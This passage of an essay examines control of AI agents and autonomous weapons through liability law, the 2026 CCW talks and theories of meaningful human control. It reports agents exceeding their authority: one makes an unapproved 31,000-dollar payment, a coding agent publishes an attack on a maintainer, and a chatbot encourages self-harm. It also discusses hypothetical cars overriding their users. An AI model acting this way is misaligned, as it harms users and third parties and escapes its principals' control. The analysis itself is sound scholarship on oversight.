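| Tool use | The person controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaborative planning: the agent acts | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| Collaborative planning: the person acts | The AI system recommends and the person decides whether to follow | A professional relying on an adviser | The person, if the system made its uncertainty clear; the developer, if it did not |
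| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | Frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

An incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026 illustrates the contractor model. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised the goal but had not seen the means the agent chose. Yao argues that such a general request should not authorise so large a commitment. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make one without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority to sign contracts or make payments.

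A harmful, unauthorised step counts as drift only if the log shows either that no chain of subgoals connects it to the person's request, or that the agent adopted a new final aim without consulting the person. Yao's example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm, although nobody told it to. One incident can fall into several categories. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. Its operator had authorised it to find bugs and write blog posts, which fits collaborative planning, but composing the attack was closer to drift.

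Neither scheme would let everyone escape liability on the grounds that the agent acted on its own, a defence that California now bars by statute. If an agent abandons its task, under Lior's scheme liability would fall on the principal, which will often be the company using the agent, whereas Yao would release the user and hold the developer liable.

I find the contractor model the least convincing part of Yao's framework.

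Someone who hires a human contractor escapes liability because they have no right to dictate how the work is done. People who delegate to an AI agent usually keep that right but don't use it, and under *Mersey Docks* an unused right still counts as control. A victim can also sue a human contractor but not an AI agent, so Yao has to pass the liability to a developer or deployer.

The frolic model has a different difficulty, since a frolic depends on what the employee intended. Yao looks at the log instead of asking what the machine intended, but this works only if the log is complete and accurate. The firm that keeps the log may be the one facing liability, so Yao would allow courts to draw conclusions against a firm whose records have gaps.

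### Subordinates with nothing to lose

These doctrines all developed around human subordinates, who understand orders and have reasons to fear disobeying them. The crane driver in Liverpool could lose his job and a camp guard could face a court martial, but an AI agent has no wages or liberty to lose. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, add that a legal agency relationship requires consent, fiduciary duties and a shared understanding between two legal persons, and that software can supply none of these. They also argue that an AI system's independence weakens its principal's direct control, so the analogy fails for the principal as well as the agent.

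Lior makes a good argument that liability does not require the agent to understand or fear anything, because the threat of having to pay only needs to influence the principal. Mukherjee and Chang also want to trace responsibility back to people. They propose that courts treat an AI system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence of what the people behind it intended, could foresee and took care to prevent.

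A companion article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), argues that human and machine contributions are often too entangled to separate, and recommends strict or no-fault liability for the enterprise in such cases. If this is right, even a complete log may not show where an agent departed from its user's plan, which would favour Lior's approach over Yao's.

The reply is weaker as a defence of control itself. In place of discipline, a principal can rewrite an AI agent's instructions, remove its permissions or replace it, all without a hearing. Current agents can also follow plain-language instructions, including new ones given during a task. But the prospect of dismissal influences employees even when nobody is watching, because they know someone may find out later. With an AI agent, the principal must rely on how the developer trained it and on the limits built into its access. The power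 to punish, half of the *Čelebići* test, has no clear equivalent.

In the invented case, the company had the right to control the purchasing agent at 10:05, because it could tell the agent what to buy and how. It would probably pass the *Tadić* test too, because it organised and funded the agent's work, but not the *Nicaragua* test, because it was not directing the particular orders that went wrong. Under *Čelebići*, it had the power to prevent further purchases, though with a three-minute delay. Until the alarm at 10:12, however, it may have had no reason to know that it should use that power. Lior would probably hold the company liable to any outsiders harmed, perhaps together with the developer. Under Yao's framework, if the faulty orders were still a means of restocking, the company might avoid liability as the agent's user but still face it as the deployer that failed to set a spending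 cap.

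## Control as human judgement over the use of weapons

The legal tests of custody and authority mostly determine who is responsible for harm after it happens. In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and many governments want a person to think about an attack before it kills anyone. A commander can have complete authority over a missile battery, and the power to stop it firing, without considering whether a particular dot on the radar is an enemy.

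### "Meaningful human control"

In early 2013 the British government assured Parliament that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, thought this assurance could mean very little. *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which the group published that April, called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

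Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They started from two premises. The first is that almost nobody accepts a machine that applies force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not have control in any substantive sense. The acceptable minimum is somewhere above that, and they used "meaningful" to refer to this minimum without defining it.

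The words "individual attacks" matter at least as much. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires the people who plan an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. If someone launched a weapon that spent a week picking its own targets across a province, and counted the whole week as one attack, a single judgement would cover dozens of strikes in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

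Advocates have published several lists of what meaningful control requires, and the lists overlap heavily. They require the person to understand the weapon, including what triggers it and how it can go wrong, and to know about the target and its surroundings. In a memorandum of November 2013, Article 36 wanted attack planners to know why a system had suggested a particular object and what the weapon would do in that place, and it wanted a human to start each attack by a positive act. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, added a demand for enough time to deliberate on the target, the need for the attack and the likely accidental harm. Its standard also requires a way to call the attack off quickly.

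Limits on area and duration make the other requirements achievable, because what a person knows about a place soon goes out of date. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes loitering munitions such as the Harpy, which search a general area for a class of target, such as enemy radars, and fly into whatever matches. Someone who launches one for ten minutes over desert they have just surveyed has a fair idea of what it will hit. If it circles a town for six hours, an ambulance may park beside the radar in the fifth hour, and the person who launched the weapon cannot take that into account.

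Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) against demanding more of autonomous weapons than of ordinary ones. Soldiers have long fired artillery at map coordinates with only a rough idea of who was there, and nobody can call back a shell. They would accept an informed and conscious decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, a properly tested weapon and a trained operator. This is a workable standard, but it drops the chance to intervene after launch, which matters much more for a weapon that flies around for six hours than for a shell that lands within a minute. (Philosophers have since rebuilt the phrase around two conditions, tracking and tracing, that apply well beyond weapons.)

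### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In November 2012, five months before Article 36 called for "meaningful human control", the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised version that replaced it in January 2023 keeps this requirement.

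The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon can meet this definition even if its operator can override it. Schraagen notes that "once activated" implies that a person switches the weapon on, so the definition does not describe a machine that starts a war on its own.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing, trained operators, and controls they can understand. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or request instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden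 or massed attacks.

The United States explained its choice of words in a 2018 working paper for the UN weapons talks. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, the setting and the function, and a computer may perform some functions better than a person. The United States prefers "judgment" to "control" because an operator may control every function of a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex, with hardly any judgement. A commander can also exercise judgement through automation, for example by using a guided weapon that is more likely to hit the intended target.

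The reflexive operator and Roff and Moyes's button-presser show that the United States and Article 36 agree on one point: a person pulling the trigger does not by itself show human judgement. They disagree about when that judgement must be exercised. On the American view, a considered decision about how, where and why to use a weapon can be enough, even if the weapon then chooses among several targets. Article 36 wants people to exercise judgement over each attack.

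Under the American phrase, the government that uses the weapon also decides what level of judgement is appropriate, so outsiders can seldom show that it fell short. The phrase's flexibility makes this weakness hard to fix. "Meaningful" would be just as vague on its own. It gets its meaning from the lists of requirements, and states have never agreed on a single list.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop IHL, focuses less on adjectives than on kinds of weapon. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. States could keep other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets, on how long, where and at what scale they are used, and on the situations in which forces use them. A human would have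 to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on targeting people that would cover systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans such mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killing, since it might attack civilians or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Another reason for the ban is that police forces, criminals and terrorists might acquire the weapons.

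For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike these, other objects become lawful targets only through how people use them. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon detects it.

Rules of this kind, such as a ban on weapons that target people, are easier to check than a rule about human judgement. An inspector can determine whether a weapon is built to attack people, but would struggle to tell how carefully an officer thought before using it. However, the ban applies no matter how well someone supervises the weapon, so a government that trusts its own supervision will resist it.

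### The September 2026 report

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts tried to formulate elements of a possible instrument, "without prejudging its nature". The group's chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (transcript in United Nations, 2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

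Several drafts of the text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise that combined the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and left out "meaningful". The table traces the main clauses from those drafts to the revision that the chair circulated on 3 September, and includes the interpretations that he and others put on record the next day.

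| Clause | Earlier drafts | 3–4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons count | States disputed whether design purpose or primary function should matter | What the system is capable of doing decides |
| The human role | November 2024: a ban on weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Understanding the weapon | July 2026: predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation; someone's understanding to be ensured | Ensure that the system can be understood |
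| Making and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | December 2025: states "shall refrain" | Chair removed the paragraph |
| Permitted targets | December 2025: only military objectives by nature | Already gone from the July draft; the ICRC asked for it back |

The definition is broader than some states wanted. In the last-day session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair said for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole clause. A drone sold for surveillance would therefore count if it could also find and attack targets unaided. He drew the line according to who picks the targets. A weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning an attack have themselves identified the particular enemy formation they send it against. If they instead give it a class of objects, such as radars, and leave it to find them, it falls within the definition.

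The November 2024 draft of the clause on the human role would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says that in December 2025 the chair moved the phrase from the part of the text on existing legal obligations to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. By September 2026 the wording had changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" no longer covers "control" in the new wording, so a reader could imagine software doing the controlling. Greece said it preferred the original wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations transcript).

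Türkiye's statement on the last day matters more than the order of the words. It joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase. It also held that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission limits that a person has authorised beforehand. This reading does not bind other states, but a consensus text does not prevent them from adopting it.

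The amendment on understanding weakens something that Article 36 considered basic. According to the UN transcript of the 3 September session, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure only that a system *can* be understood. A weapon could meet this standard if its designers could explain it, even if the sergeant operating it could not.

He dropped the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal. Switzerland called the revised text the minimum it could work from, but thought it kept the basic structure of prohibiting some systems and regulating others.

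Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concludes that the adopted report does not reflect all the progress states made, but is enough to start negotiations. States that want a treaty can point to the report's definition based on capability, while states that do not want one can say that the rest of it restates the law they already follow.

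### The November 2026 Review Conference

It was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, to decide whether to turn these elements into a treaty. The proposals differed mainly in pace. Seven countries from several regions had asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

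Russia and the United States opposed new law. Both had argued for some time that existing law is sufficient, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Since the CCW works by consensus, either could block a decision.

Løvold, who writes a newsletter that favours a treaty, followed how the wording was weakened during the final night. Delegates began with a mandate to negotiate a protocol, which would have been binding. They then considered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have two more years to do this, and have not decided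 whether the instrument will be binding.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports two reactions to the mandate to begin drafting an instrument on these weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The Swiss are right that states had never before agreed to draft such an instrument. But the mandate does not commit states to prohibiting anything, and any state that disliked the November outcome can veto the next one.

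### Weapons that act within seconds

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in less than seven seconds. No crew can deliberate in that time, so in the 1970s engineers developed automatic guns, such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, to defend ships. As Schraagen describes it, a person activates the gun and sets the range of speeds and approach angles that count as a threat. The gun then searches for, tracks and fires at anything within that range, including friendly aircraft. People supervise it as it runs and could physically disable it. The gun needs no AI, but it is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

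All three approaches can allow these guns. The Pentagon exempts many such defences from senior review. The ICRC's restrictions allow them because they attack objects, defend a small area and have human supervisors. Article 36's requirements are harder to satisfy, since nobody weighs up the individual shot. The strongest argument for the guns is that the crew made the judgement earlier, when they decided that anything approaching the ship at that speed and angle, in those waters, at that hour, must be a missile. That assumption becomes safer as the area gets smaller and the period shorter. The supervisor's power to abort adds little within seven seconds, though the supervisor can stop a gun that keeps firing at the wrong things.

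American forces used this arrangement in Iraq in 2003 with the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to act, and a human decided to fire.

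The British defence ministry's 2004 accident summary lists causes that closely match the failings advocates of meaningful control want to prevent. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats and neglected false alarms, and the army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The summary adds that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. Waiting a little longer might therefore have saved the Tornado, although it would have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

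On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had kept launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that when the system falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. She intended only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready.

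In March a person made the decision that both the American and the British phrases require, but did so on bad information and with too much trust in the machine, which researchers call automation bias. In April nobody decided to fire. An officer misunderstood what her order would do. Requiring human approval would have addressed the April failure, but it had already failed to prevent the one in March.

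In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the shootings with the number of chances the Patriot had to make such an error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate would have produced some deaths. This is a fair defence of the Patriot's accuracy, but it also shows why accuracy cannot replace judgement about each case. The more choices a weapon makes, the more errors it will make, even if errors are rare, and each error needs somebody able to recognise it.

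### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir that helps military staff find and choose targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to the *Newsweek* article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). On average, they struck at least one target every 86 seconds.

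Humans could have had much more than 86 seconds to think about each target. That would have been the limit only if one person had considered all of them, one after another, on the day itself. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Much of the work also happens in advance. Schraagen notes that deliberate targeting can involve hundreds of people over months, and planners may have approved many of the Iranian targets long before the first aircraft took off. Even reviewing each of 1,000 targets for two hours would take only 250 people working one eight-hour shift.

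The average does mean that no single commander can have given each strike more than a minute and a half of personal attention that day. A target file that an analyst prepared carefully in January may be wrong by March, so a force that strikes 1,000 places in a day must recheck 1,000 files shortly beforehand to know what is there now. To find out whether people judged the targets, an investigator would need to know how many reviewers there were, how recent their information was, and how often they rejected the software's proposals, since reviewers who never reject anything are probably not exercising judgement, however long they take.

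One strike in the campaign killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Its causes remain in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *Newsweek*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

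Each explanation would point to a different failure of control. If the intelligence was out of date, the planners did not know their target, and an officer who spent a whole afternoon studying the same file could have made the same mistake. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, the person with the power to stop the strike either never heard the warning or was not persuaded by it. Over-reliance on AI would mean that a human approved the target without really judging it. Amodei's assurance about the final decision could be true in all three cases.

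The Geneva talks may not cover Maven, because they concern weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, whereas Maven proposes targets and people order the strikes. But both Article 36 and the American working paper said that a person who accepts a computer's suggestions under time pressure is not exercising real control.

By Article 36's standard, nobody was in control of the purchasing agent at 10:05, because no person had considered most of its orders and the supervisor could not have stopped one in time. The American standard gives more weight to the company's earlier decision to use the agent. The company might meet that standard if managers had tested the agent, set limits on what it could buy, and made it stop or ask when it could not stay within their intentions. The ICRC's approach would add narrow limits on what the agent may buy and for how long, and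 would prohibit the agent if the company could not predict what it would do.

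## Control as a system's responsiveness to human reasons

Both sides of the weapons debate want a person to have thought about an attack, though they disagree about when. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a test that covers the system as well as the person and doesn't require anyone to watch the system while it works. On their account, people have meaningful control of a system only if its behaviour depends on human reasons and at least one person understands the system and can fairly be held responsible for it.

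### The responsibility gap

The two philosophers wanted to solve a problem that Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and it seems unfair to blame any human.

An ordinary machine's operating manual helps settle who is to blame. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

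Nobody can write such a list for a machine that learns while it works. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross and uses the record to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that they gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and the rover relied on experience it had gathered since landing. Machines that learn by trial and error will make errors even when everyone involved has done their job well.

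Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises his argument, a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Sparrow considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found none of them suitable. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, but Veluwenkamp points out that even if they are right, designers still need to make sure that the right person has control.

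The problem with the manual remains even for an AI agent whose model stays fixed between updates, because nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do when told to keep a warehouse stocked.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the choice that Matthias offered. They think people can give machines more autonomy and still keep control, if "control" means what it does in the theory of free will developed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In 1998 Fischer and Ravizza asked how much control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them. They thought people could be responsible for an action even if they could not have done anything else.

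Suppose a learner driver turns left because a road sign points left. Unknown to her, the instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car left if she had not. She could not have made the car go right, but she did steer it, and she steered it for a reason. Fischer and Ravizza call this *guidance control*. It has two conditions:

- The mechanism that produced the decision must respond to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, it would recognise that reason in a good range of circumstances, and would lead the person to act on it in at least some of them. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may fully accept that they ought to help and still be unable to go outside.
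- The mechanism must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and similar manipulation. People make a mechanism their own partly by accepting that others may judge them for what it leads them to do. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin.

The words "would recognise" describe how the mechanism works and do not imply that the person could have brought about a different outcome. Similarly, a glass in a padded box is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody can get it out of the box.

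Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the theory to machines. Some philosophers already hold that a person's thinking can include tools outside the head. If an autonomous system is part of the mechanism through which people act, we can ask whether the whole mechanism, including both the people and the machine, responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anyone. The first question becomes the condition of tracking, and the second becomes the condition of tracing.

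### Tracking and tracing

A system *tracks* human reasons if it would have behaved differently had the relevant reasons been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this wording from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you see a tennis player win match point on television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Rain has stopped play, though, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. He goes on to win this year too, so your belief is true, and you had good grounds for it. But you did not know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

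A weapon has to pass this kind of test in two respects. It must detect children at the target if they are there, and not if they are absent. It must also respond to the commander's reason to spare them by holding its fire. The system need not be infallible, but people have to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

A system can have a good record without tracking what it is supposed to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and got every new picture right. It relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To discover this, somebody has to change the relevant fact and see whether the output changes. Responsiveness to human reasons has to be tested in the same way, and the account requires that people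 be able to demonstrate and verify it.

*Tracing* means following responsibility for an outcome back to an earlier human decision. A drunk driver may be in no state to make responsible decisions when she crashes, but she is responsible because of her earlier decision to drink. For a machine, at least one person involved in its design or use must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame them for what it does. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, no one meets both requirements and there is a responsibility gap.

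A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a farmer protects a flock with a device that uses the classifier to scare off wolves. The device fails the tracking condition because it reacts to snow, but it meets the tracing condition because an engineer at the manufacturer knows that it does and accepts that she will be to blame when the device terrifies the farmer's dogs. Suppose the farmer then replaces it with a device that reliably tells wolves from dogs and does what the farmer has reason to want. The new device meets the tracking condition, but it fails the tracing condition because its makers have gone out of business and the farmer neither understands it nor expects to answer for it.

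A system can pass both tests and still not be good. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war because she wants an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control, because the weapon does what she deployed it to do and she is clearly guilty.

### Braking now and arriving safely

A single action can serve many reasons. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work the next day. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges such reasons on a scale. *Proximal* reasons are simple and close to the action, such as the intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are more complex and usually further away in time, such as the plan to arrive safely. Laws and social norms are even more distal, and often reflect the reasons of people who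 are not in the car.

They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla was driving with its "autopilot" on when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The driver had received several warnings to take the wheel. The company argued in its defence that he had not been monitoring the car properly.

The car did respond to his proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to reach his destination alive, and the car was not built to respond well enough to that. It did not detect the lorry. It also could not recognise earlier that he was in no position to take over, so it did not slow down and stop at the side of the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation would have given him more meaningful control. He lacked control partly because the car could do too little by itself, so a machine's autonomy does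 not always come at the expense of human control.

Agents that work through many small tasks can fail in a similar way. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full diary, but over a week most refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head considers mentoring students an important duty and would reject this pattern. The agent has followed her proximal reasons and missed a distal one. To avoid this, Baum and colleagues want principals to set out their distal reasons before the agent starts.

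### Why nobody needs to be watching

Tracking depends on how a system would behave if things were different, so a system can track human reasons at any speed. An anti-missile gun that would hold its fire if the approaching object were an airliner tracks its crew's reasons in this respect, even if the crew could not have reacted in time. Long delays do not rule out tracking either. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a vehicle on Mars that responds faithfully to a driver on Earth, but about 14 minutes late.

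Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can exercise morally relevant control through technology and at a distance. This is the main reason their account could still apply as agents become faster. They disagree with some critics of autonomous weapons, who insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They partly agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch a weapon. But they doubt that procedures are enough, because a commander may follow every step without really understanding how the weapon copes with a particular battlefield, or whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

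People can also make tracking easier by simplifying the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road closed to cyclists.

The account sets a high standard for the system, though it doesn't require a person to watch it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasons that matter in war. For example, a weapon might have to distinguish civilians who had apparently joined the fighting from other civilians. They concluded that a weapon that started attacks by itself in an unpredictable environment would not be under meaningful control. Speed can also cause trouble indirectly, because a faster agent gets into more unusual situations each day. If nobody is watching, its owners must have established beforehand that it would respond properly to those situations.

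### Whose reasons count?

The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, so they could belong to the user, the designer or a legislator. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the difficulty with a story about John, whose car is driving him home late at night when it reaches the scene of an accident. He knows he should stop and help, but he is tired and tries to drive on. The car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help.

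The car acts on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and the duty to rescue is more distal than John's plan to go home. On this account, the car may be under meaningful human control, but not John's. If anyone has that control, it is the society whose rule the car enforces.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on this rule. They say that designers could give users' reasons more weight, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. This is a fair reply, but almost every system follows somebody's reasons, if only its designer's, so whether a system is under control depends on whose reasons count as relevant. A dispute about who controls an agent then becomes a dispute about who ought to control it, which no test of the agent's behaviour can settle.

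### Reasons that hold for everyone

Veluwenkamp thinks writers on tracking have confused two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, such as the fact that it will rain. Someone who takes an umbrella on a dry day because they believe it will rain has a motivating reason but not a normative one.

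Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. Drug addicts act on motivating reasons whenever they satisfy a craving, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons they have for stopping.

Classical utilitarianism and many other moral theories hold that moral reasons are the same for everyone. If braking an autonomous car would prevent an injury, its operator and its designer have the same reason to want it to brake. A car that responds to this reason tracks the reasons of both, so tracking cannot show which of them is in control or which should answer for a crash.

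Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. One is to deny that all moral reasons are shared, which would mean rejecting some widely held moral theories. Another is to return to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people, but then the account can no longer draw support from theories of responsibility. The third, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to let tracing alone determine who is in control and responsible. Tracking would then require only that the system respond to the right reasons and facts, regardless of whose reasons they are.

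Another reply, from Baum and colleagues, is that many reasons come with a person's role. The head of the research group has a duty to mentor her students that a stranger does not share, because she supervises them. An agent that responds to this duty is tracking *her* reasons, even if the duty ultimately rests on moral principles that hold for everyone. Baum and colleagues accept that their reply works only where there is a principal with a definite role. Most agents that companies use have such a principal, but the reply does not cover the duty to prevent an injury, which the operator and the designer share as human beings.

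A system that responds to a person's normative reasons may also not be under that person's control in the ordinary sense. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where they will gamble away their child's college fund. The addict has excellent reasons to stay at home, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse to go. If it refused, it would be responding to the addict's normative reasons, yet it would be odd to say that the addict was controlling it.

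### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often don't determine one best action. In an example Kozlovski takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't. More information or computing power would not help, because there is no common unit for comparing the two lives.

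If such cases are common, as Kozlovski believes, a system needs some way to act when the reasons don't settle what to do. For example, an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages might negotiate or punish, and justice, speed, deterrence and reconciliation favor different responses. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to assign each of these a number and calculate the ideal response, and objects that the scale of proximal and distal reasons seems to need such numbers.

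This objection is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose scale ranks reasons by how closely they influence an action, not by how important they are. Their simple rule needs only that ranking. But the objection still applies when the conflicting reasons are equally distant from the action, as justice and reconciliation may be.

Tracing has a related problem. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient when the reasons equally permit giving it to another. The doctor who follows the recommendation must be able to justify it. She can cite the first patient's age or general health, but other facts favour the second patient, and neither set of facts explains why the system chose the first.

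Kozlovski discusses several remedies but leaves the solution to future research. A system could decline to make a recommendation whenever the reasons don't settle the choice, though it might then be of little use. Its designers could choose a more precise standard, which would settle the matter somewhat arbitrarily. Or, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, a person could commit to one of the options and so create a new reason to choose it. Chang's suggestion seems to fit human control best, because it leaves to a person just those choices that the machine has no basis for making. But if the person must commit separately in every case, the agent has to stop and wait. A company can avoid some of these delays by committing in advance, for example by telling its agent to prefer local suppliers whenever other considerations leave the choice open.

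### A well-behaved system that nobody can redirect

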